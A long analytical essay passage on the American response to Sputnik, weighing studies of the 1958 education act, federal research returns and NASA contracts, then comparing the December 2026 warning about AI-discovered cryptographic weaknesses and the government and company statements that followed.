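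The Foundation had also prepared its case for more research money. On 15 October 1957, eleven days after the launch, its director sent Eisenhower a report with a request for a significant increase in federal support for basic research. Federal research contracts at universities had already grown from $169 million in 1955 to $229 million by early 1957, according to Douglass, who thinks Sputnik greatly expanded an existing trend.

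### Had bad schools caused the lag?

Much of the support for the act came from a belief that the Soviet Union had reached space first because it had better schools. Douglass writes that the connection seemed obvious to the American public. It may have seemed obvious by 1958, but most people in the early Baltimore poll had no explanation for the Soviet success.

Some critics were attacking American schools before Sputnik. In late 1956 the historian Arthur Bestor told U.S. News & World Report that Americans were less educated than they had been fifty years earlier. Interviewed again after Sputnik, he said "the first satellite bears the label, 'Made in Russia'" because of the trivialities of "life-adjustment education", a movement to teach practical skills for everyday life. In March 1958 Life magazine compared a studious Moscow schoolboy, Alexei Kutzkov, with Stephen Lapekas of Chicago, who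 joked about being unable to solve a geometry problem, though one student from each country was very little evidence about its schools.

Bracey (2007), in *The Sputnik Effect*, calls the explanation absurd, and the dates support him. Life-adjustment education began in 1945, so a pupil who started high school that year would have been about 26 in 1957 and only a few years out of college. (Bracey says two years at most, but four is closer.) The men who ran the rocket programmes had left school long before it began. Wernher von Braun was 45 in 1957 and had gone to school in Germany.

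In September 1956 the Army flew a rocket whose fourth stage was filled with sand. Bracey argues that a working fourth stage could easily have put a satellite into orbit. The administration had held the Army back by choosing Vanguard, a decision that better geometry teaching would not have changed.

In Oklahoma City, Eisenhower had made a more careful version of the argument, about the future supply of scientists and engineers. This concern was reasonable, and people had raised it long before the launch, but Sputnik was poor evidence for it.

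The National Science Foundation pointed out that Americans had won 34 of the 67 Nobel Prizes in the sciences and medicine between 1943 and 1956. This suggests that American research was strong, but the prizes are a poor measure of the schools of the 1950s, because they were for older work and several winners had grown up in Europe.

### What evaluations found

In 2005 the White House science office asked the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, what the act had done. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005), in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, studied the loans, school equipment, fellowships and guidance programmes. They concluded that all four "contributed to general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college.

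This cautious finding does not establish how much of the rise would have happened anyway. The first baby boomers turned 18 in 1964, while the programmes were running. In July 1958, before the act passed, the House committee reported that college enrolment was already likely to double by 1970. Students were also borrowing more before they could get federal loans. At the University of Michigan, loans rose 40 percent in 1956–57 and another 45 percent in the following months.

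The act's rules make its effect harder to measure. The government divided the loan money among the states according to how many full-time students each already had. States with growing colleges therefore received more money, and in a simple comparison that growth would look like an effect of the loans. The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) followed up the act's fellows, but students who win fellowships are likely to do well anyway. A convincing study would have to compare them with similar students who just missed out. No causal study seems to isolate the act's effect on degrees or careers.

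Rose argues that the National Defense Education Act and the Higher Education Act of 1965 helped women eventually overtake men in earning bachelor's degrees. Veterans' benefits had gone overwhelmingly to men, but the new loans were open to women on the same terms. Women usually found it harder to get private money for college, so equal access to federal loans helped them more. Rose told Inside Higher Ed that this was "accidental egalitarianism", because lawmakers had not set out to help women in particular.

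By 1960 women made up 49 percent of the college freshmen who had taken out student loans. This supports Rose's point about access, but it does not show how many of these women would have skipped college without a loan, and the number of women earning degrees had risen steadily through the 1950s. A Scholars Strategy Network brief based on her work (2014) goes too far in claiming that the act made college loans available to women for the first time, since many colleges had lent money to students before 1958. It is safer to conclude that the act removed an obstacle for tens of thousands of women when the number earning degrees was already rising.

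The act's political effect is easier to see. McClure said it ended the opposition to federal aid for education. He exaggerated, because Kennedy's education plans stalled in Congress and large-scale aid to schools did not come until 1965. But the emergency programmes outlasted the alarm. The original act allowed new borrowers only until 1962. In 1964, Congress's *Public Law 88-665* authorised $195 million for the loans in fiscal 1968 alone, more than twice the amount for any year in the original act. The fellowships ended in 1973, but the loans continued under other names, and the language programme supported Ponte's study of Uzbek during the American war in Afghanistan.

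## Whether the response was overreaction or productive investment

Judging the response to Sputnik means asking whether Americans overestimated the danger, whether what they bought was worth the money, and whether they would have bought it anyway without the scare. These are separate questions, because a government can exaggerate a threat and still spend well, even if it would have paid for the same things a few years later. People sometimes describe Sputnik as a fortunate scare because the education act, NASA and ARPA all outlasted the alarm that produced them, but that judgement merges the three questions.

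### How far Americans overestimated the danger

Americans badly overestimated the Soviet missile force, and the missile gap they feared did not exist. It is harder to say whether their response was an overreaction by the standards of 1957, because nobody then knew how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

Uncertainty can justify spending on a danger that never arrives. A family that insures its house has not wasted the premium if there is no fire. A senator who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the Soviets would have a large missile force by 1960 could sensibly vote to disperse the bombers and keep more of them on alert.

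The insurance argument is weaker for hundreds of extra American missiles. A missile build-up gives the other side a reason to build too, whereas insuring a house does not make a fire more likely. The Jupiters in Turkey also later gave Khrushchev something to bargain over. Eisenhower had seen the U-2 photographs, so he had less excuse than the senator for spending so much on this insurance.

Many Americans also feared that the Soviet Union would pull ahead in science. That fear was reasonable in 1957, though the Soviet economy never caught up. But better research and teaching can be worth paying for even without a rival, so the size of the danger matters less for this part of the response than the return on the money.

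### The research budget before and after

Federal research spending doubled within four years of Sputnik, and funding for basic research tripled, according to *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline from The Science Coalition, which campaigns for such funding. Consumer prices rose by about 6 percent between 1957 and 1961, so inflation explains very little of these increases.

When Sputnik flew, the U.S. government spent a little over 1 percent of gross domestic product on research. That rose to about 2 percent during the space race of the 1960s, while business spent about another 1 percent, according to *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (Pethokoukis, 2025). The shares have since reversed, with business now spending about twice as much as the government.

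NASA accounts for much of the rise. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023) puts its budget at about $7 billion in 1961 and $51 billion in 1966, both in 2021 dollars. At its peak, NASA received more than 0.7 percent of GDP. If all of its work counted as research, that would be about a third of all government research spending. NASA's share of the federal budget in 1966 was nearly three times that of all civilian federal research in 2020.

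A simple comparison of the budget before and after Sputnik overstates the satellite's effect, because spending was already growing. Federal research contracts at universities had risen by more than a third between 1955 and early 1957. At that pace they would have doubled in less than five years even without Sputnik. The pace might not have lasted, though, because Congress had trimmed the military budget only months before the launch.

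### What NASA's contracts did for manufacturing

NASA chose the contractors it thought most likely to get astronauts to the Moon, and those companies might have grown quickly anyway. Comparing firms with and without NASA contracts would therefore make the space programme look better than it was.

To identify industries suited to space work without relying on NASA's own choices, Kantor and Whalley digitised the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology and extracted the scientific terms. They then measured how closely the text of each American patent from before 1958 resembled the estimates.

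This works because Soviet engineers chose technologies that spaceflight required or that they were already good at. They had no reason to favour a field because American companies were about to do well in it. American industries whose old patents resembled the Soviet programme had skills that the space race was about to make valuable, regardless of NASA's opinion of those industries.

The data come from ten censuses of manufacturing between 1947 and 1992. In the 2023 version, each observation is one industry in one county in one census year, and the sample covers 19 industries in 86 urban counties. Kantor and Whalley counted an industry in a county as having high space capability if its patents scored above the median. They treated transport equipment and electronics as the space industries, because these received 89 percent of NASA's spending on manufacturing contractors.

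They then compared growth after 1958 in two steps:

Effect = (space industries with high capability − space industries with low capability) − (other industries with high capability − other industries with low capability)

The first bracket shows how much faster the well-prepared space industries grew. Some of that difference might come from having many advanced patents, which would help other industries too, so the second bracket removes that part. The method assumes that the gap between the brackets would have stayed the same without the space race. That gap hardly changed between 1947 and 1958, which makes the assumption more believable.

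The favoured industries expanded by roughly 35 to 50 percent relative to the others in employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials and parts it buys). Kantor gave these figures in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview about the final version of the study. The industries made more by adding workers and machines, without becoming more productive, and the growth did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. Inventors also moved towards the places with space work, so some of the talent those places gained came from other places.

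The final version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) calls the economic effects "only modest". Growth was 50 percent, but the contracts were enormous, and each dollar NASA spent added only about 30 cents to local output, a fiscal multiplier of 0.3. According to Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, ordinary government spending typically adds 60 to 80 cents.

The country got a Moon landing as well as the economic effects of the spending, so a multiplier of 0.3 does not mean that NASA wasted 70 cents of every dollar. Whalley argues that people should judge the programme by how much they value sending someone to the Moon and back. That is sensible, but those who defend Apollo this way give up the claim that it paid for itself through new technology.

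Kantor argues that the effects were weak because NASA mostly combined and sped up existing ideas. In 1966, the economist Robert Fogel already doubted that research aimed at a single mission would produce much commercial technology, and a survey of space scientists published in 1972 found that NASA's contributions had been mostly incremental.

### From "meaningful" to "modest"

Kantor and Whalley were more favourable to the space race in their 2023 working paper. They wrote in the abstract that the programme "had meaningful economic effects", and in the conclusion they gave some support to people calling for a new Sputnik moment. They had already found no gain in productivity, so that finding did not cause the change of tone.

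The estimate of the multiplier fell from 1.6 in 2023 to 0.3. The 2023 estimate was close to the 1.8 that other economists had found for local government spending in general, so NASA's contracts looked about as good for the economy as other spending. With the new estimate, they look clearly worse.

Part of the drop may come from how the 2023 version counted output. It scaled value added up to total output, which includes the parts manufacturers buy from other firms. Total output in American manufacturing is usually a little over twice value added, so leaving out this step would cut the multiplier from 1.6 to about 0.75, which would not account for the whole drop.

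The 2023 version also estimated that NASA's contracts earned society a return of 77 percent a year. This figure was always a doubtful measure of what the country gained, because it counted the full output of the expanded industries as a benefit, even though many of their workers would otherwise have been making something else. A multiplier one-fifth as large would also imply a much lower return.

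Even the final estimate covers only part of the response to Sputnik. It leaves out NASA's own laboratories, its grants to universities and any benefits outside manufacturing, and it stops in 1992. Gaetani and Whalley (2026) find in *Old Space, New Space* that the largest surge in space innovation came in the 1990s, as new markets for space technology opened. Some of that surge probably drew on Apollo-era skills, but because it came thirty years later, when there were new customers, it is weak evidence that the spending of the 1960s was productive.

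### Civilian and military research

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023, since revised) examines the whole country instead of comparing counties. Fieldhouse and Mertens read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress had made each large change to the research budgets of five federal agencies since 1947. They excluded 46 of the 257 changes because these were responses to recessions, inflation or similar short-term conditions, which could directly affect productivity (how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and equipment). They kept the creation of NASA after Sputnik. They then tracked productivity for fifteen years after each change.

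Productivity hardly moves for several years after an increase in funding for civilian research. Then it starts to climb, and the gain becomes clear after eight to fifteen years. An increase large enough to raise the government's accumulated stock of research by 1 percent eventually raises business productivity by about 0.2 percent. Part of this gain comes from the additional schools and roads that state and local governments build after such increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the direct effect of the research at about 0.11 percent.

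The government's stock of research has averaged 6.6 percent of a year's GDP, so adding 1 percent to it costs about 0.066 percent of GDP. Dividing the 0.11 percent gain in output by that cost gives a rate of return of about 1.7, meaning each extra dollar of research adds roughly $1.70 to output every year while the knowledge remains useful. *The Returns to Government R&D* uses more careful calculations and reports returns of 140 to 210 percent. An earlier abstract of the paper gave 150 to 300 percent, so the estimate has come down but is still very high.

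For military research, the study found no lasting gain in productivity within fifteen years, and its estimates of the return were too imprecise to be useful. Secrecy is one likely reason. Another is that increases in military research funding go mostly to developing particular products (up to 66 cents of each extra dollar), while civilian increases put more into basic research, whose results can be used more widely. Military research might also pay off after more than fifteen years, which this method would miss.

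Much of the new money after Sputnik went to missiles, bombers and military satellites, so the case for that spending has to rest on security. Its supporters in 1957 generally defended it on those grounds, and claims about economic benefits mostly came later.

NASA is the awkward case because Fieldhouse and Mertens count it as civilian. When they looked only at changes in NASA's budget, productivity again rose by about 0.2 percent, but later than it did after other civilian increases. Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gain.

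Both results could be right. If NASA's work led to better electronics that every county could buy, a comparison between counties would miss the benefit, but national figures would show it. But NASA's budget has had only one very large rise and fall, and American productivity growth happened to be fast in the 1960s and slow in the 1970s. Fieldhouse and Mertens control for many other influences, but it is hard to isolate NASA's effect with only a single boom to study. Their main result holds when they leave NASA out, although it becomes less precise. The evidence for civilian research in general is therefore stronger than that for Apollo.

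Other work also supports a positive return. Using seventy years of company data, Dyèvre (2024) found in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* that firms' productivity grows more slowly when they have less public research to draw on. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the worldwide returns to American civilian research are about twice the domestic returns, so counting only American gains misses about half the benefit.

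In *No to ARPA*, a paper against state funding of science, Kealey claims that government research adds nothing to economic growth because private companies invest without help. That fits Kantor and Whalley's findings on NASA contractors fairly well, but it is hard to reconcile with the two national studies. Economists are much less sure how large the benefits are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* describes the estimates as "wildly different" depending on the method, and Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) finds little consensus either.

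### How much became higher pay

A larger research budget does not buy proportionally more research if it pushes up scientists' pay. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists grows slowly, so when the government suddenly spends more, some of the money goes to raising the pay of existing scientists. He found this effect was especially strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. He concluded that studies that ignored it could overstate the effect of government research spending by 30 to 50 percent.

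This problem is probably worst when spending rises quickly. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that more civilian research money leads to more new doctorates in science and engineering, but only after seven or eight years. NASA's budget grew from $7 billion to $51 billion in just five years. In the meantime, its contractors had to hire many of their engineers away from other work.

Higher pay is not a pure loss, since the scientists have the money and good salaries may attract students to the field. Fieldhouse and Mertens compare government spending with the productivity that followed, so their returns should already reflect much of this cost. Goolsbee's argument is mainly an objection to the speed of the response. Eisenhower's technicians made a similar point in 1957, when they told him that more money would not markedly speed up the missiles.

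### McDougall's technocratic state

Walter McDougall's 1985 history of the space age, *...the Heavens and the Earth*, focuses more on how Sputnik changed American government. McDougall used the word "technocracy" for a state that funds and directs technological change for its own purposes. He argued that the Soviet Union was the first such state, and that the United States began to copy its rival after Sputnik.

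This account is fairly favorable to Eisenhower because he tried to limit the change. In a passage that Kantor and Whalley quote, McDougall says Eisenhower wanted the country to be "a leader, not the leader in space". Kennedy then committed the country to an all-out race. In McDougall's view, Apollo's success encouraged politicians to believe that government could manage social problems in the same way.

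Eisenhower warned of this danger in his farewell address of January 1961, saying that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". He had appointed the first full-time presidential science adviser, which may have made him more alert to the risk.

The budgets only partly support the idea of a lasting change. NASA's share of federal spending fell to 1.92 percent by 1970 and stayed between about 0.75 and 1 percent from 1975 until the end of the century. Business now pays for most American research. If the state had been steadily taking control of technology, its share would not have shrunk like this.

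McDougall could fairly reply that he was writing about what people expect of government, and that those expectations can outlast budget cuts. After 1958 few politicians argued that the federal government should stay out of science education or civilian technology. But before Sputnik the government had already built the atomic bomb and was spending more than a billion dollars a year on missiles. The state McDougall describes began in the Second World War. Sputnik mainly extended it to schools, universities and the pursuit of prestige, and we cannot judge from the economic studies whether that was good for democracy.

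### Whether democracies need a fright to pay for science

Some admirers of the response argue that only a shock can make a democracy spend enough on science. Political incentives give this argument some support. If research takes eight to fifteen years to raise productivity, a president who funds it will leave office before most voters benefit. Foreigners receive about half of the gain, and the early benefits go mainly to scientists and engineers, who are a small part of the electorate.

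Politicians also cut research easily when they are not frightened. ITIF's *CHIPS Act Could Boost US Productivity* (2025) reports that federal research spending fell by 60 percent as a share of GDP over the last three major rounds of deficit cutting. Congress rejected every student aid bill in 1956, then passed one in 1958, after Sputnik.

Research spending can also grow without a shock. Fieldhouse and Mertens's history of research budgets includes large increases with other motives. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950 out of a general concern for the country's science, Richard Nixon expanded cancer research, and the National Institutes of Health grew gradually over several decades. Voters and politicians are apparently willing to fund research in the hope of curing a disease.

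Shocks also don't reliably lead to investment. In January 2025 many commentators called a new AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek a Sputnik moment. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says there was no response comparable to that of the late 1950s, when the National Science Foundation's funding tripled in a year.

When a shock does raise funding, too much money may arrive at once and then be withdrawn. NASA's spending fell by more than half between 1965 and the mid-1970s. A student who started college in the autumn of 1958 and went on to a doctorate would have finished in about 1966 or 1967, just as funding began to fall. *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, questions the assumption that much more research money is always much better. Steady growth would probably have suited universities better,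 if Congress had been willing to provide it.

### The United States without Sputnik

If the U.S. Army had launched a satellite in 1956, a year before the Soviets launched theirs, some of what followed in 1958 would probably still have happened. The missiles, a reconnaissance satellite and the new school physics course were already under way. The country would probably have ended up with most of them, though perhaps later and with fewer missiles.

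The education act is more doubtful. Without Sputnik, Congress might not have lent money to ordinary college students until it passed larger education laws in the 1960s. It would probably have created a civilian space agency eventually, because scientists wanted one and someone had to run the satellite programs, but the Pentagon might have kept control for longer. The Moon landing is the least likely, since even Sputnik was not enough to start the race to the Moon.

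The alarm over Sputnik probably made the most difference to Apollo, whose wider economic benefits are uncertain, and to student loans, whose effects nobody has isolated. It made less difference to civilian research, which has the best evidence of high returns, because that research was already expanding.

Even so, bringing research forward can be valuable. At Fieldhouse and Mertens's rates of return, a dollar of civilian research in place three years early adds about four to six dollars of output. But those rates are averages for the whole postwar period, and a budget that triples in four years will probably pay for some weaker projects.

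Nobody in 1957 had such estimates. The economist Richard Nelson wrote in 1959 that since Sputnik it had become "almost trite" to say the country spent too little on basic research, but he was only then setting out the economics behind the claim. Companies usually cannot keep all the benefits of their discoveries, so they do less basic research than the country needs. This gave Congress a sound reason to spend more on research whatever the Soviets were doing. Later studies have strengthened the case for that spending, but the extra missiles look less justified in light of the satellite photographs.

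An American satellite in 1956 might also have only postponed the alarm. Korolev's rocket would still have been much more powerful than any the Americans had, and a Soviet cosmonaut would probably still have been first into orbit. The United States might then have had its Sputnik shock in April 1961, under a president more willing to race and without a civilian space agency that had spent two and a half years preparing.

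## The encryption warning of December 2026 compared with October 1957

On 2 December 2026 the US government announced that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. By 6 December Bitcoin had fallen sharply, Britain had confirmed the discovery, and two companies had said it came from their unreleased models. As in October 1957, most people had to judge a danger from what officials chose to tell them. But this time the discovery came from American companies instead of a rival government, and hardly anyone could check it.

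Cryptography protects information with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the right key. Two families of methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, secure most web traffic, online banking and card payments. A powerful enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but governments and businesses have spent years preparing to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

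The switch had deadlines before the warning. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to move their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that agencies had until 2035 to finish the rest.

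### From 30 November to 6 December

At the start of that week, on Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a different discovery, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Its unreleased Claude models had found the attack. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it would need far more computing power than older attacks that were already impractical. There were also rumours that AI was about to settle P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption.

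On Wednesday the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together presented "a significant threat". It added that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

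The same day, the NSA joined the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in a much calmer statement. They began with American leadership in technology and the prosperity it had brought, and mentioned the discoveries only later. They judged that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

The two texts are compatible. A weakness that nobody can exploit this month may still endanger information that must stay secret for ten years, because a spy agency can store an encrypted message now and decrypt it later. Some equipment also has built-in cryptography that its owners can't easily update, so the wrong device bought today can remain a problem until it is replaced. But readers had to work this out from one text that called for immediate action and another that said there was no immediate threat.

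Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare, backed the switch in a joint statement that day. Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, was more dramatic on social media, writing "Do not ignore this" and adding that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). By the next morning, experts were urging calm and pointing out that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

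The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement late on Thursday. NIST was still confident in its post-quantum standards and promised to retire the old ones sooner. But the statement named no algorithms, and NIST's assessment seems to have covered only the work Anthropic had published, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

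Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was more direct. He told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", though he too saw no immediate threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that he also said the discovery concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's published work. His statement was useful confirmation from a second government, but the NSA had briefed the British, and it is unclear how far they had checked the mathematics themselves.

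Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during these days, while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. In guidance issued with its warning, the NSA had told operators to remove several cryptographic methods that were not approved for government use, including some that cryptocurrencies rely on. It did not say that any of them had been broken, but the guidance gave investors a plausible reason to sell. The timing alone does not show how much of the fall the warning caused. The fall also does not show how serious the weaknesses are, because most sellers knew no more about them than anyone else.

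On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The statement said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had "always existed". The companies said they were withholding their methods and would move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

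| Question | Public answer by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately |
| What do they affect? | Some cryptography now in use, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
| Which algorithms? | Withheld |
| How would an attack work, and how much computing power would it take? | Withheld |
| When did the companies find them? | "In recent months", with the exact dates withheld |
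| Is anyone in danger now? | Both governments and both companies saw no immediate threat |

### Calming the public together

Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe Saturday's statements as a coordinated attempt to avoid repeating the confusion of the days before. The companies acknowledged consulting the government closely on "what to disclose and when". The White House circulated their statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A US official told Axios, "People don't need to hoard food. The world is not ending."

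The next day, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a more worrying account, reporting that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

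VandeHei names no sources for this, and neither company mentioned a pause on Saturday. But they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That could have been a reply to a request to stop, or they may have been defending their research to the public.

### Who found it and who could check it

The Soviet Union announced Sputnik to the world in 1957, whereas the American companies that made the 2026 breakthrough told their own government first. No rival had beaten the United States this time, so there was no humiliation to avenge. The fear was that someone else might find or steal the same results, since, as the two companies wrote, "American labs are not the only research labs."

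Radio listeners could check on Sputnik for themselves, but in December 2026 only the companies and the people they or the government had briefed could examine the weaknesses. Soghoian understood that those people were sworn to secrecy. In this respect the warning was more like the Soviet missile announcement of August 1957, which most Americans ignored, than like Sputnik.

People probably took the 2026 warning more seriously because of who gave it. TASS was boasting about a Soviet weapon, whereas several of the eight companies sell services that depend on secure encryption and had little to gain from casting doubt on it. This is less clear for Anthropic and OpenAI, because such a discovery also advertises the power of their models. The agencies could also point to long-unsolved mathematical problems that AI had recently solved, which made further surprises easier to believe.

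Outsiders could read the attack that Anthropic published on 30 November, and they soon agreed that it threatened nothing in use. The secret findings had no such public review, and people guessed about them instead. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had heard from a reliable source that one widely used standard was "broken", and warned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a method broken as soon as an attack beats its promised level of security, even if the attack would still be impractical.

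### What officials held back

Eisenhower withheld the U-2 photographs to protect the flights, whereas officials and companies in 2026 withheld details that could help an attacker. A hostile researcher who learned even the name of an algorithm would know where to look. This is at least as good a reason for secrecy as Eisenhower's. But his photographs were reassuring, and nobody outside the briefed group could say whether the details withheld in 2026 were reassuring too.

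The case for withholding the dates of the discoveries is weaker. The dates might help a rival judge how quickly the models were improving, but they would not reveal an attack. They would also show the public how long the companies and officials had waited before warning anyone else.

Both governments also kept quiet about a step they had taken. Eisenhower had secretly ordered a backup rocket before he told reporters there was no race. If VandeHei is right, the Trump administration had asked companies to stop part of their research before the agencies told the public there was no immediate threat. These steps suggest that officials were more concerned than they showed in public, but they do not prove that officials were lying, since a government can reasonably prepare for a danger it thinks is some way off.

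In 1957 the editor of Aviation Week treated the secret radar tracking of Soviet missiles as a scandal. VandeHei reported months of secret talks and thought they looked like "smart, proactive thinking".

Soghoian was more suspicious and asked whether the NSA had already known about the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, in which case an earlier warning might have spared everyone a rushed upgrade. He had no evidence that it had. VandeHei's report that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency is weak evidence that it hadn't known, because an agency could also be alarmed to learn that others had found something it already knew.

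### How consistent the officials were

Both governments began with mixed messages. The agencies in 2026 were more disciplined than Eisenhower's officials, and none of them ridiculed the discovery or predicted disaster. But they issued two documents for different readers on the same day, and the public read both. NIST, which civilian businesses would naturally consult, then waited a day and said little.

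Washington recovered faster in 2026 than in 1957. The White House and the companies were making the same main points three days after the first warning, while Eisenhower gave his first televised speech on Sputnik almost five weeks after the launch.

But when the two companies and the government agree in advance on what to disclose, their matching statements are weaker evidence than independent ones would be. The NSA also has a reputation problem that Eisenhower, a popular general, did not have. According to Soghoian, much of the cryptography community regards the agency as a malicious actor, though he also found it the most useful source of technical information that week. The public was depending on this distrusted agency, and the experts who had seen the evidence could not speak freely.

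### Whether anyone named a rival

Everyone in October 1957 knew the rival was the Soviet Union. But in the NSA's warning and the joint agency statement, officials referred only to "adversaries" and "nation-states", and the companies did not name a country either. VandeHei mentioned China in his account of what intelligence officials privately feared.

This restraint gave the public less reason to see the discovery as a contest, but it was incomplete. The agencies described American leadership in AI as essential to the security of the country's digital infrastructure, and Clayton called cooperation with the companies essential to American commercial leadership and national security. Readers could easily infer that the unnamed rival was China. Still, no official said that China had the discovery or was close to it, whereas in 1957 Senator Russell declared within days that the Russians had the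 ultimate weapon.

### What the warning sped up

The most visible result by 6 December was a faster move to existing defences. As with the Army's satellite in 1957, an alarming event made a ready plan more urgent. In March, Google had moved its recommended deadline for the switch forward to 2029, a year earlier than most others. The NSA had also announced measures under Trump's June order. Anthropic and OpenAI now aimed for the first half of 2027.

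Better encryption makes other countries' spying harder, but it does not threaten them as hundreds of new missiles did. If the request for a pause was real, the government was also trying to slow the research that had caused the alarm, whereas Eisenhower could not ask Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, to stop his work.

Speed has risks even in defence. Soghoian compared the switch to the Y2K repairs, when organisations rewrote software that could not handle the year 2000, but said the switch lacked the years of planning and testing. A bank that changes its cryptography in a hurry may lock out its own customers. The NSA answers that delay also costs money, since organisations that buy equipment with outdated protection now may have to replace it. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, described the switch as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency, which seems the most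 sensible reading of what officials had disclosed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration already had a body to coordinate its response. On 4 October 2026, which happened to be the 69th anniversary of Sputnik 1's launch, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

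The agencies wrote about "SI companies" in December because Trump had decided to call AI "super intelligence", a decision that TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reported at the end of September. They did not mean that anyone had built a machine more intelligent than people in every way.

Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before the announcement, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed a voluntary accord at that meeting on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

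The Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began with a 120-day clock, which would run until about mid-February 2027, and told the companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That threat may carry weight even though only a voluntary accord backs it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

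In his statement on 5 December, Clayton gave two aims: keeping America's lead in these technologies and protecting the safety, security and prosperity of its people. He did not explain what should happen when these aims conflict. For example, a pause in research might make people safer but let a competitor catch up.

The companies' private warnings in the summer came before the Force in October, but they may not have led to it. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly played a role" in the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. That is a reasonable guess about why Trump picked Clayton, but it does not establish why Trump wanted the Force. The December warning came too late to have caused it. ARPA and NASA, by contrast, came after the public alarm over Sputnik, and their founders used that alarm to win support for them.

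The choice of an intelligence chief also differs from Eisenhower's choice of a civilian agency for space. Breaking codes has much more obvious military value than most space work did, and VandeHei argues that only the NSA has enough skilled staff to test the strongest models' ability to do it. However, a body led by an intelligence chief will probably find it easier to keep secrets than to explain itself to the public.

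### The dialogue with China

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

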